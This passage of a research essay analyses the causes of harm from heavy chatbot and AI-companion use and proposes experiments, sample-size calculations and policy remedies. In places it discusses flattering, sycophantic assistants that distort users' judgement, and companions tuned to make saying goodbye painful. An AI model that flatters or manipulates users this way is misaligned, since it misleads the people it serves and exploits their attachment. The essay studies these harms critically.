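*Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025) used a different method, taken from research on drugs. The researchers asked 420 university students in Bogotá to make hypothetical choices between keeping AI for one, two or four weeks and receiving money to go without it. The sums ranged from about $2.40 to $24, payable immediately or in three months.

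The students scored about 65 out of 160 on a dependence questionnaire, which the researchers consider low. Their scores had no significant relationship with how much money they required to give up AI. This is weak evidence that feeling dependent has little to do with how much people value AI, because the amounts make little sense. On average, students required about half as much to give up AI for four weeks as for one, and both averages were below the smallest sum on offer. For one week without AI, they also accepted less money when it was delayed, although a delay should have made them ask for more. Some may have misunderstood the questions or not taken them seriously.

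Better answers still wouldn't isolate present bias, because the study delayed only the money. The researchers also needed to delay the AI use, for example by asking people to choose between AI use and money for tonight, and then to make the same choice for a night next month.

### Mistakes about the product and about oneself

Mistaken beliefs explain the harm from flattery well, because people think a flattering assistant is being fair. They also explain the harm to the maths students, who didn't realise that copying answers had set them back.

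Something other than weak self-control could also explain harms from conversations that people never meant to have, since those people had no plan to break. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from AI usually begins by accident. For instance, someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. Emotional support makes up only about 3% of interactions on general-purpose platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude, but about a quarter of American users say they have turned to AI for it.

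Giving people information is the obvious way to tell ignorance from present bias. Someone who was merely mistaken about a harm will change both tonight's choice and next week's plan once they learn of it, while someone with present bias will still choose differently for tonight than for next week. The warnings about flattery weren't a fair test because they didn't tell people which reply had misled them. It would be fairer to show students their scores on a test taken without AI and then see whether they used AI differently.

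People can also understand a product but misjudge how it will change them. Suppose a month with a companion chatbot brings 20 units of pleasure, and giving it up afterwards causes 30 units of distress. A new user, who feels no bond with it yet, predicts only 5 units of distress. This user expects to gain 15 units overall but loses 10, even if they are perfectly patient.

Either inattention to habit formation or projection bias could lead to that 5. An inattentive user never considers that a bond might form. A user with projection bias may know that people get attached but still chooses as if today's feelings will last. Allcott and colleagues treat the two mistakes alike in their model because they have the same effect on use. Researchers could tell them apart by asking people how much they will want the app in six months. Inattentive users will guess too low, while those with projection bias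 may guess correctly but ignore their own answer, as the social media users did.

To separate either mistake from present bias, a developer could announce a price rise a month ahead and see, as with the cigarette taxes, whether users cut down before it takes effect. Present-biased users who took the habit into account would cut down early, but users making either mistake wouldn't. Users' moods when they subscribe might also help distinguish projection bias from present bias. Under projection bias, someone who subscribes for a year on a lonely evening chooses as if they will be that lonely all year, so people who subscribe on bad days should be more likely to regret it. Present bias gives no reason for a user's mood when subscribing to affect what they want months later.

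### When the product changes what people want

Perhaps some users make no mistake, and the product changes their tastes. The most direct evidence comes from the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which asked participants at the beginning and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report these results:

| Daily conversations with ChatGPT | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
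|---|---|---|
| Personal | Up 11.6% | Down 10.3% |
| Open-ended | Up 9.5% | Down 5.4% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Researchers chose the topics at random, so the differences are unlikely to reflect the kind of person who confides in a chatbot. The differences don't fit present bias well either, because a present-biased user keeps the same plans but doesn't follow them, whereas here people's stated preferences changed.

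That doesn't prove that their tastes changed. Shi and colleagues think people found AI better at support than they had expected and revised their beliefs. If so, people may just have learned something true. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also ask how supportive people expect an AI to be. If two people have the same expectations but the one with more experience of chatbots still prefers the AI, a change in tastes is the more likely explanation. The trial also found no significant effect on time spent with other people, so it is uncertain whether anyone acted on the new preference.

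*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences through experience instead of having them ready-made. It cites research showing that choosing something can make people value it more, particularly if they had no strong preference before. Asking people what they want also influences their answer.

Most of Padiyath and colleagues' students said the exercise had changed how they thought about using AI, and many of those had given it little thought before. If such a student later broke a rule, they went against a wish they had formed only a few weeks earlier because a course assignment asked for one. The lapse wouldn't show temptation overcoming a long-standing wish, which is a problem for any test that compares use with plans.

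### When everyone else uses it

People may also be caught in a collective trap, where each person uses a product because others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Suppose students compete for grades. If nobody uses AI, each student gets 8 units of benefit, mostly from learning, but a student who alone uses it gets 10. If everybody uses AI, each student gets 5, and one who works unaided gets only 3 because their grade suffers by comparison. Each student is better off using AI whatever the others do, so they all end up with 5 instead of 8, even if none of them is impatient or misinformed.

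A programmer in Milton and colleagues' study noticed "a pressure in the world to move faster", which made spending hours on a problem unaided seem a poor use of time. To test whether students are trapped by this kind of pressure, researchers could offer them a limit on their own AI use and, separately, let them vote on a limit for the whole class. Students with weak self-control should want the personal limit if they know about the weakness. Trapped students would refuse the personal limit, because it would put them behind the others, but would vote for the class-wide one.

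This explanation fits schoolwork and jobs better than companionship, because people don't compete with each other for comfort. Still, a free evening is worth less to someone whose friends are all at home talking to chatbots.

### People who simply value it

Some people use AI heavily on purpose and are happy doing so. A quarter of the students in Padiyath and colleagues' study had already settled on how to use AI, and some of them had decided to use it extensively. One just wanted to pass, get the degree and find a well-paid job, and would "rather get the points and not understand". Another expected to spend their career correcting AI's work and saw no reason to practise anything else. They could be wrong about the job market, but they were following their own plans.

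Users like these should want the same amount of AI for next month as for tonight. They should still want it after learning about its side effects, and happily return to it after being paid to take a break from it. Naive users may seem equally content, but they repeatedly use the product more than they predicted.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person at once. A student might misjudge how much they are learning, feel pressure from classmates and be too tired to resist. This is a good reason to vary one cause at a time, as the social media experiment did, rather than infer a single cause from heavy use.

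### Is hyperbolic discounting the right model?

Some economists doubt that choices which look hyperbolic have much to do with impatience. Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue in *Complexity and Time* (2023) that delayed rewards are hard to value, and that people who struggle with the calculation make rough estimates instead.

For example, suppose someone really discounts money by 1% a month. To them, $100 is worth $99 if it comes in a month and about $89 if it comes in a year. But they find these values hard to work out, so each answer they give is halfway between the true value and a vague guess of $80. They answer $89.50 for the month and about $84 for the year, which takes off more than $10 for the first month and only about $5 for the next eleven. An economist would see strong present bias in these answers, although the person has none.

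To test their idea, Enke and colleagues asked people to value immediate payments that were first reduced by a fixed percentage several times over, which took the same arithmetic as discounting. People's answers showed the same patterns as choices about delayed money, and their errors predicted their own choices about delayed money.

This is a serious problem for estimates of β that come from choices between sums of money. It is less serious for the social media findings, which rest largely on the limits people set for themselves. Someone whose only problem is that the future is hard to value has no particular reason to trust yesterday's estimate over today's, or to pay to be bound by it. The difficulty of valuing the future may matter more for slow harms, though. It's hard to work out what one missed phone call does to a friendship, and people might neglect the harm for that reason alone.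 If so, stating the harm in simple terms should bring people's behaviour closer to their plans.

Gul and Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), accept that temptation is real but do without a conflict between present and future selves. In their model, a person has one consistent set of preferences, which covers the options they would like to have available as well as the option they would like to choose. A set of options A is worth

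U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u is how good an option is and v is how tempting it is. Both x and y can be any option in A. The person picks the option with the highest total of u and v. The last term is the strongest temptation on offer, so anyone who resists it is worse off than if it had not been on offer.

In the earlier example, an evening with the chatbot brought a benefit of 10 and a later harm of 15, so its u is −5. Suppose an early night has a u of 0 and no temptation (v = 0). If the chatbot's v is 4, its u + v is −1, so the person goes to bed, but resisting lowers the evening's value by 4, to −4. If they had deleted the app that morning, the value would have been 0. If the chatbot's v is 7, its u + v is 2, so they open it, and the evening's value is 2 − 7 = −5.

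In the β–δ model, a user who would have gone to bed anyway gains nothing from a cap, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model such a user would pay up to 4 for one. The user's view of whether the cap is a good idea also stays the same over time, so economists don't have to decide whether to side with the earlier or the later self.

Researchers can measure the strain of resisting temptation separately. Ek and Samahita gave people a tedious task with tempting YouTube videos available and let them bid for a device that would remove the videos. The device worked only some of the time, so some people who had wanted it faced the videos anyway. The researchers could then compare the bids with the money people actually lost to temptation and the psychological strain it caused them.

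Chatbots may impose a similar strain. Padiyath and colleagues observe that students who wanted to keep their rules had to exercise self-control over hundreds of decisions, while using AI freely required none. As in Fudenberg and Levine's model, the strain can harm people who hardly use the assistant, and counting only hours or messages will miss it.

### Attachment, addiction or neither?

In public debate, people often call heavy chatbot use an addiction without making these distinctions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 studies and concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural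 addiction.

Psychologists define attachment and problematic habits strictly. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. A habit counts as a problem only if the person loses control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities or carries on despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every day may do none of these things.

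*People are not becoming "AIholic"* raises a similar objection to the scales that researchers use to measure "ChatGPT addiction". At least four exist, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and the paper compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier moral panics about new technology. Milton and colleagues' results suggest that such scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. The young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the scales' statements, perhaps because they worried about losing their abilities rather than about craving a chatbot.

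The review's conclusion is about what researchers have proved so far, and their evidence is poor. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of AI dependence and related topics, rating 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. The review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* has its own weaknesses. It covers work only up to 2025 and isn't exhaustive, and the team no longer had the records of its original search.

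Critics of the review could point to how users react when a companion changes or disappears. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve after an update alters their companion's personality. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* includes a study of Replika users who spoke of "losing a lifeline" after companions were wiped. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* reports that users reacted with grief and anger resembling withdrawal when Replika removed its erotic role play. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis, though this is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations.

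Distress at separation is one of the four marks of attachment, so the grief is reasonable evidence of attachment and a partial answer to the review. It is much weaker evidence of addiction, because people also grieve for things they enjoyed in moderation. It doesn't indicate present bias either, since a patient and well-informed user would also be upset to lose a companion they valued.

Whether chatbots are addictive also matters less for internalities than it might seem. Someone can lose an hour's sleep to a chatbot every night without being addicted, and the addict in Becker and Murphy's model has a strong habit but no internality.

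### Which cause fits which harm?

No single explanation fits all the harms, and several have more than one plausible cause.

| Harm | Best-supported cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time and sleep | Present bias | Mostly social media experiments, since there is little direct evidence on chatbots |
| Less human contact among users of general assistants | Ignorance of a side effect | One deactivation trial, whose participants mostly wanted help with tasks |
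| Less human contact among heavy companion users | Unclear, because loneliness also leads people to companions | Surveys |
| Emotional dependence | Habit formation or changed tastes, which users may not foresee | Month-long trials that measured feelings and stated preferences |
| Lost skill | Present bias in learners who know the cost, and mistaken beliefs in those who don't | Chess players for the former, maths students for the latter |
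| Distorted judgement | Mistaken beliefs | Several large experiments on flattery |
| Harm to partners and friends | The user doesn't bear the cost | Follows from the definition of an externality |
| Acute crisis | Unknown, though false beliefs often play a part | Individual cases |

Present bias may matter more than the table suggests. Lost sleep fits the model better than any other harm, but few researchers have studied sleep loss in chatbot users. There have been much larger experiments on flattery, which present bias was unlikely to explain.

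## How could the long-run harms be measured?

Repeating the social media experiment with a chatbot would show how much of people's use comes from weak self-control. Researchers could use the same two treatments, a temporary payment for using the product less and optional limits on use, and keep measuring harm after both have ended.

### A chatbot version of the experiment

The trial needs heavy users, because someone who chats for five minutes a day has little to cut. As in the original, the recruitment ads shouldn't hint at the subject, or they will mainly attract people who already want to quit. Researchers then assign each person at random to payment or no payment, and separately to limits or no limits.

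| Weeks | Payment | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | None | None |
| 4–6 | Announced | None |
| 7–9 | $2.50 for each hour cut | Available |
| 10–12 | Over | Switched off |
| 26 | Final survey and tests | Final survey and tests |

Chatbots are harder to track than phone apps because people also use them on laptops and inside other products. Zhao and colleagues' ChatGPT deactivation trial used a browser extension that read each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on other devices. The extension could detect a forbidden ChatGPT message sent from a phone, but the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports for other assistants used on phones. A trial that pays people to use a chatbot less should therefore count all their AI use, since participants could otherwise earn the money by switching to a rival chatbot.

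Minutes are also a poor unit for some harms. A student can copy a week's homework in two minutes, so a trial on lost skill might pay students for each full answer they don't request. A trial on companion apps might pay users for each evening they spend without the app.

Before each three-week period, researchers should ask people how much they want to use the chatbot and how much they expect to, which separates the lapses they foresee from the ones they don't. Allcott and colleagues asked for forecasts in advance but asked about ideal use mainly in retrospect. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 minutes, which would be too generous for someone who chats for 20 minutes a day. Rewarding accurate forecasts might also tempt people to make theirs come true, but raising the reward from $1 to $5 had no clear effect on how much participants used the apps.

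Asking people about their plans can also create plans they didn't have, as it seems to have done for some of the programming students in Padiyath and colleagues' study. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants how they want to use the assistant, then check whether the other half behave differently.

Allcott and colleagues paid people for using less than their earlier daily average, rounded up to a whole hour. Someone who had averaged 70 minutes was measured against two hours, so they could earn about $42 over 20 days without cutting down. The rounding gave people whose use had crept up a reason to cut down, but rounding up to the next 15 minutes would keep that incentive for less money. As before, announcing the payment three weeks early tests whether people prepare for it. For anyone who depends on a companion, being paid to cut down is also gentler than a complete ban, since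 they choose how far to go.

It is hard to decide how strict limits should be, which *SwitchTube* (2026) calls a universal challenge for tools of this kind. People will ignore a limit they can lift immediately, but a limit they can't lift may interrupt useful work. Researchers could again randomly vary how long people must wait for an extension. They could also let people set limits by time of day, such as blocking their AI companion after 11 p.m.

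Switching the limits off in week 10 would be a new step, to test whether weeks of restraint weaken the habit. Allcott and colleagues couldn't test this because they left their limits available to the end. If restraint does weaken the habit, people should keep using the chatbot less for a while after the limits are removed.

The trial should measure sleep, time with friends and unaided skill throughout, and again in week 26, because some effects may appear only after a treatment ends. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people who had gone without AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant on the trial's last day. Late results like these could be due to chance, so researchers should name their main outcomes in advance.

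Participants also drop out of long trials. Allcott and colleagues lost fewer than 6% of participants after assigning them to treatments, and the losses were about equal across groups. They paid most of the fee at the end and held two surveys before the treatments began, so that unreliable participants would leave early. They then warned participants that dropping out later "can really damage the entire study" and let them leave at that point.

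### Putting a price on temptation

Suppose the payment of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 50 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by 20. The limits show how much extra use temptation causes, and the payment shows what charge would remove the same amount:

charge that cuts use by one hour = 2.50 ÷ (50/60) = $3.00

temptation = 3.00 × (20/60) = $1.00 an hour

Temptation makes people chat as much more as a payment of $1 an hour would. If they also chat for five minutes a day longer than they predicted, the same conversion gives 3.00 × (5/60), or 25 cents an hour, so they fail to foresee a quarter of their temptation.

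The user loses less than $1 for each excess hour, because the first of the 20 excess minutes is nearly as good as whatever the user would have done instead, and only the last is worse by the full rate of $1 an hour. The average loss is 50 cents an hour, which over 20 minutes comes to about 17 cents a day, or $5 a month. People who understood their own temptation should be willing to pay about that much for the limits, so asking them to bid for the limits is a way to check this estimate. Much higher bids would suggest that temptation is stronger than $1 an hour, or that people find it tiring to resist.

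The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Each extra dollar cuts use by the same amount. People may give up their least valuable minutes first. If $1 alone would cut use by 30 minutes, then removing 20 minutes takes only about 67 cents. Randomly offering people different rates would test this.
- There are no habit effects. Habit formation would make the effects of both treatments grow with time, so researchers should compare the same early weeks of each. The $1 may still be about right, but temptation will cause more than 20 minutes of extra use in the long run.
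- The limits remove all temptation and nothing else. If they remove only half of it, the true figure is $2. Researchers can estimate the share by asking both groups how much they would still like to cut down. When Allcott and colleagues did this for social media, their estimate rose from $1.09 an hour to $2.82. The error can also go the other way, because a limit that interrupts a useful conversation removes minutes the user had good reason to want.

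The $1 covers only harms that people already know about. To put a dollar value on the others, researchers could give a random group accurate information, such as their own scores on a test without AI. Suppose this lowers the amount people want to use the chatbot by 10 minutes a day. Since $1 an hour is equivalent to 20 minutes, the overlooked harm comes to about 50 cents an hour. Wanted use is the right measure because actual use also reflects temptation. The method would put both kinds of internality in the same units if people understand and believe the information.

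### The price of a month without AI

Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would need to go without it. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a single, randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. They estimated that a month's access was worth $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, the average implies that Americans gain $172 billion a year from AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates these figures, puts the annual gain at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion 12 months earlier, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

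If there is an internality, these figures are too high, because people don't subtract harms they haven't taken into account. In the example of one evening with a chatbot, the user would want a payment of 1 to stay away, although the evening leaves them 5 worse off.

The survey asked about a month starting the next morning, which should remove some of this error. Nearly all of the month is in the future, so present-biased users can weigh its pleasures and harms evenly. Sophisticated users who expect to overuse AI will ask for less money. Naive users will still ask for too much, because they imagine a month in which they use AI as planned. In the worked example, they ask for up to $5 a month too much, which is small compared with the average of $124.50 but nearly half of the median.

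Asking people in advance doesn't capture harms they haven't noticed. If each hour of use does 50 cents of unnoticed harm, an hour a day adds up to $15 a month, which is more than the median user would want in exchange for giving up AI for that month. On these invented numbers, at least half of users would be better off without AI, but the average user would still gain a lot because some people value AI so highly. Each $10 of monthly harm that the average user overlooks would reduce the national total by about $14 billion.

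Habit complicates the figure further. Someone attached to an AI companion may demand a large sum to give it up because losing it would be distressing. That sum measures how much they value continuing, but not whether they are better off for having started. Researchers could ask the same people again after a month without the app. If the sum falls, part of the original amount may have reflected habit, or people may have learned that they could manage without AI.

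Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. They call these externalities, though the user bears most of the harm. Some errors also make their figures too low. About 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation doesn't count any value above that amount.

The offers were also hypothetical. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to make them real. People choose between keeping Instagram and giving it up for a month at a series of prices. The researchers then pick one in 150 respondents and one of the prices at random, and pay the person to leave Instagram if they chose to at that price. A version for AI assistants would also need a way to check that people stopped using them.

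### How many people would it take?

Experiments measure changes in use much more easily than changes in well-being. In a trial with two equal groups and one survey at the end, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570. *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 176 per group for an effect of 0.3 and offers 16 ÷ d² as a quick estimate of the group size.

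Many of the effects found so far are closer to 0.1 than to 0.3. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.3 on loneliness, and found one of 0.10. With a single survey at the end, a trial of that size could reliably detect only effects above about 0.22, even if nobody dropped out. They measured loneliness five times, which helped a lot, but by a rough calculation from their results, the trial had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10.

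Trials with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. In this one, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate of the reduction in loneliness would have been at least three-quarters too large.

Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the number needed. With one survey before the treatment and r surveys during or after it, the required number is multiplied by

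(1 + (r − 1)c) ÷ r − c²

where c is the correlation between one person's answers at different times. For an effect of 0.1, this gives the following numbers per group:

| Surveys | Answers vary a lot (c = 0.3) | Answers are stable (c = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| One after | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| One before, one after | 1,430 | 800 |
| One before, four after | 600 | 450 |
| One before, ten after | 440 | 380 |

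McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends repeated surveys for noisy outcomes that change a lot from one occasion to the next, such as business profits. Last night's sleep and the number of friends someone met this week are probably of this kind. A maths score is more stable, so one test before and one after provide most of the information that repeated tests would.

When outcomes are noisy, researchers should adjust statistically for people's first answers rather than subtract them from later ones. With c = 0.3, subtracting would raise the number of people needed to about 2,200 per group, more than would be needed with no first survey. McKenzie's World Bank blog post *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power* also explains that more surveys help only if they cover a longer period or reduce memory errors. If people could remember three months perfectly, one question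 about all three would be as good as a question every month.

Extra surveys can't make a slow harm appear sooner. The formula assumes the effect is the same at each survey, but neglecting friends may do little damage in the first month and a lot by the twelfth. Averaging the early surveys with the later ones would then hide the harm.

Imperfect compliance makes effects even harder to detect. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week group, 81% of those who finished the trial had stayed off AI throughout. If the rest were unaffected, the measured effect would shrink to 81% of its true size, and the trial would need about 50% more people to detect it.

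Cost is also a constraint. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $22.25 for completing the surveys, plus $80 for going without AI for two weeks or $5.71 for one day. At those rates, a trial with 1,570 people per group would pay participants about $204,000. Repeated surveys could reduce the groups to 450 to 600 people each, and the total payments to between $59,000 and $78,000.

### Other ways to find the cause

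Payments and limits are best at detecting present bias and habit. Other methods suit other causes of harm.

| Method | What it can isolate | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and optional limits | Present bias and habit formation | People switch to other assistants |
| Rating the same conversation again weeks later | Costs that users come to notice | Hindsight, and missing answers from people who left |
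| Delayed test without AI | Lost skill | The test may not resemble later life |
| Developer's holdout group | The long-run effect of one feature | Users can get the feature elsewhere |
| Conversation logs | No cause, unless something was randomised | Heavy users differ from light users |
| Randomising the model's style | Harm from a behaviour such as flattery | Outside chatbot use, and often no group without AI |

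Researchers could show people a past conversation and ask them to rate it again. If ratings fall, people may have stayed too long, or they may have discovered that the advice was bad. Asking during the original chat whether they had meant to stop by then would help distinguish these explanations. If ratings fall mainly among people who had meant to stop, poor self-control is the more likely reason. Steady ratings don't rule out harm, as the Claude users with false beliefs showed.

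Testing people without AI some time after they have used it would extend experiments such as Liu and colleagues', which tested people immediately after a short session with AI. Participants should predict their scores before the test. If they correctly predict a low score and had planned to practise more, present bias is a plausible cause. If they expect a high score and get a low one, they didn't know how much skill they had lost by using AI. Testing them with AI as well would show how much the lost skill matters when they can use the tool.

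Existing records can make long follow-ups easier. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot, then tracked their medical visits three to six months after the access ended. Patients who had used the chatbot saw doctors as often as other patients, so it was fair to compare what happened at the visits. The chatbot's effect on diagnostic testing had lasted, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had permanently changed what patients asked for or whether patients had kept using other AI tools. School grades could be used in the same way to study lost skill.

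In a holdout, a developer launches a feature, such as a memory of past conversations or a row of suggested follow-ups, but withholds it from a small random group of users for months or years. Detecting an effect of only 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 people per group, which is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But the developer would have to ask people about their sleep and friendships, because longer use could mean either benefit or harm. The results would be misleading if unhappy users were less likely to answer in one group than in the other.

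Randomising the model's style avoids some of the problems with taking AI away from people. Nobody has to give up a tool they need, and everyone can spend the same time on the same topics. Ibrahim and colleagues took this approach in their trial of flattery. A future version should also give the weekly surveys to the group without a chatbot, to settle whether flattery or neutrality changed people's satisfaction with their friends. It could also test for present bias by asking some people to choose between a flattering and a frank chatbot for today, and others to choose for next week.

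Participants in such trials can still talk to other chatbots at home. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, measured regret and over-reliance. It tested whether outside use affected the results by adjusting for how often people said they used AI. With this adjustment, only four of 71 estimates crossed a threshold of statistical significance, and none of the outcomes chosen in advance was affected. That is reassuring, but the adjustment used people's earliest answers, so it can't correct for any change in outside use that the experiment caused.

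Logs are useful because they record ordinary behaviour. They can show that someone wrote "I should go to bed" and then chatted for another hour, but not how that person felt the next day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) advises researchers to distinguish between a system's behaviour, people's use of it and the outcomes for them. For example, a log might show that a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user (behaviour) and that the user asks it for advice more often (use), but this wouldn't establish that the user has become less satisfied with other people (outcome).

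Mitchell and colleagues add that the timing of messages matters. Ten mentions of depression in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may signal serious trouble. Software that assesses each conversation separately would miss the difference. A user who never mentions feeling low may also be unwell.

For rare crises, though, logs may be the only practical source of data. If none of 3,000 people in a trial had a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 people on a service with 100 million users. Researchers could also simulate vulnerable users' conversations, which puts nobody at risk. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal kinds of harm that are missing from the model's training data.

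### What only developers know

Mitchell and colleagues point out that most long-run records of chatbot use belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Users can donate their own histories, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who have deleted their accounts have no history to donate.

A developer can see which version of a model and which experimental features each user had on a given day. It can check whether people left after seeing a break reminder, and whether those who gave a reply a thumbs-up later cancelled their subscriptions. It can also keep tracking app use among people who stop answering surveys. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 439 Character.AI users, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots, but could not resurvey another 743. The company could presumably have told them how many of those 743 were still using its app.

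Developers don't usually know how their users sleep, whether they have lost touch with friends or how they do in exams without AI. In the most informative study, a developer would therefore randomise a feature and independent researchers would survey users who agree to take part. Facebook's 2020 election research project is a precedent from social media. Allcott and Gentzkow were unpaid members of the project, which produced the deactivation experiment with more than 35,000 people.

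## When would these harms justify intervening, and how?

If a trial showed that a companion chatbot reduced its users' sleep by an hour a week, people could still disagree about whether to intervene. Many users would say at night that the conversation was worth the lost sleep and say the opposite the next morning, so a policymaker would have to decide which answer to believe.

### Whose judgement counts?

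O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the plan a person makes in advance. Allcott and Sunstein (2015), in *Regulating Internalities*, offer a more general procedure, which is to find people who choose differently in two situations and ask which choice is more trustworthy. They trust choices that people make with good information, after considering everything relevant, and actively rather than by default. When someone is present-biased, Allcott and Sunstein also trust that person's plans over their impulses.

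Someone who meets all these conditions may still interpret the evidence differently from the regulator, and in that case the procedure gives no reason to intervene. The programming student who relied on AI because they only wanted the degree may well meet the conditions. So may an AI companion user who knows the risks, has thought about them and still wants to use the companion just as much next month.

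Critics think this approach gives regulators too much room. In an exchange described in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley argue that regulating people for their own good abandons "any objective notion of the public good". Allcott and Sunstein's own case study partly supports this worry. The US government estimated that fuel-economy standards for cars would bring $475 billion in net private benefits, mostly from savings that buyers had supposedly overlooked. But studies of used-car prices suggest that buyers take account of at least three-quarters of future fuel costs, and possibly all of them. Regulators can easily conclude that people are mistaken whenever they don't do what a calculation recommends. The equivalent error with chatbots would be to infer harm only from the long hours people spend using them.

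Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid taking sides between a person's conflicting choices. In their framework, staying off an app is better for someone than opening it only if they never open it when they could stay off. Suppose an evening with a chatbot causes later harm of 15 for the earlier user with a β of 0.6. If the evening is worth less than 9, the user chooses to stay off the app both in advance and in the moment. If it is worth more than 15, the user chooses to open it both times. Between 9 and 15, the user plans to stay off but then opens the app, so the framework doesn't rank the two options on exactly the evenings that a corrective charge targets.

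Asking users whether their plan or their choice in the moment should count doesn't settle the matter, because they would have to answer in advance, which favours the plan. Bernheim and Rangel show that their framework moves towards the long-run perspective if it counts only decisions in which people commit to a whole plan at once. But leaving out the choices people make each evening is also a judgement about which choices matter.

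The framework is more useful for mistaken beliefs, because it can leave out choices in which people misunderstand their options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road. Their behaviour doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's flattery for an impartial opinion is in a similar position. By this standard, the case for correcting mistaken beliefs is stronger than the case for correcting present bias, because it doesn't require choosing between a person's earlier and later selves.

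The economist Robert Sugden argues that regulators have no "true" preferences to uncover. Much of this work assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with settled preferences, and that impatience and inattention keep the person from acting on them. Sugden sees no psychological evidence for such an agent. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman similarly argue that when tonight's choice conflicts with yesterday's plan, the conflict alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A person could become consistent either by being more patient tonight or by planning less patiently.

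These are good reasons not to claim that a policy serves people's true selves. But the social media users who gave up money to keep their limits had recognised a problem and wanted help with it. Offering them a limit doesn't require a theory of an inner self. The objections have more force against policies for people who have never expressed such a wish, including fully naive users.

### When a product changes what people want

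Kirk and colleagues describe a dilemma between present and future selves, in which an AI companion can either cater to what its user wants now or challenge the user if that would do more good later. An assistant that completes a task on request may make someone feel competent without making them more capable. A more demanding assistant would cause some discomfort now for the sake of growth later.

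The dilemma gets harder if the assistant also changes what the user wants. Suppose someone who values their friends starts using a companion chatbot, and after a year they prefer it to their friends and are glad they subscribed. If they had lost access after a month, they might have gone back to their friends and been glad of that. In both cases the person approves of the life they ended up with, so we can't use their approval to tell which life was better.

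Regret is also hard to interpret. A former user may regret a year with an AI companion because they have learned something about it, or because their new friends look down on such relationships. People who have given something up may also talk themselves into not missing it.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference are hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice. They suggest designing systems that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. This suggests that asking whether users accept how their preferences changed is better than asking whether they are satisfied. For example, someone may be happy to have learned from experience that an AI is a good listener, but object on finding out that its developer had tuned it to make saying goodbye painful.

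Users would still be answering that question after the product has shaped their preferences, so it is better to ask before they start using it. A developer could tell new users that some people come to want a companion more while liking it less. Users who sign up anyway have at least accepted that risk based on their original preferences.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the harm | Remedies that fit | Remedies likely to fail |
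|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Limits set in advance, adjustable default limits, small charges | Information about a harm the user already knows |
| Mistaken beliefs about the product | Accurate feedback, less sycophantic models | Optional limits, which the user sees no need for |
| Not foreseeing a habit | Warnings before use begins, short subscriptions | Long subscriptions bought on a bad day |
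| Pressure from other people's use | A shared rule, such as an exam without AI | Personal limits, which put the user behind |
| Harm to other people | Rules or charges that apply whatever the user prefers | Anything the user can switch off |
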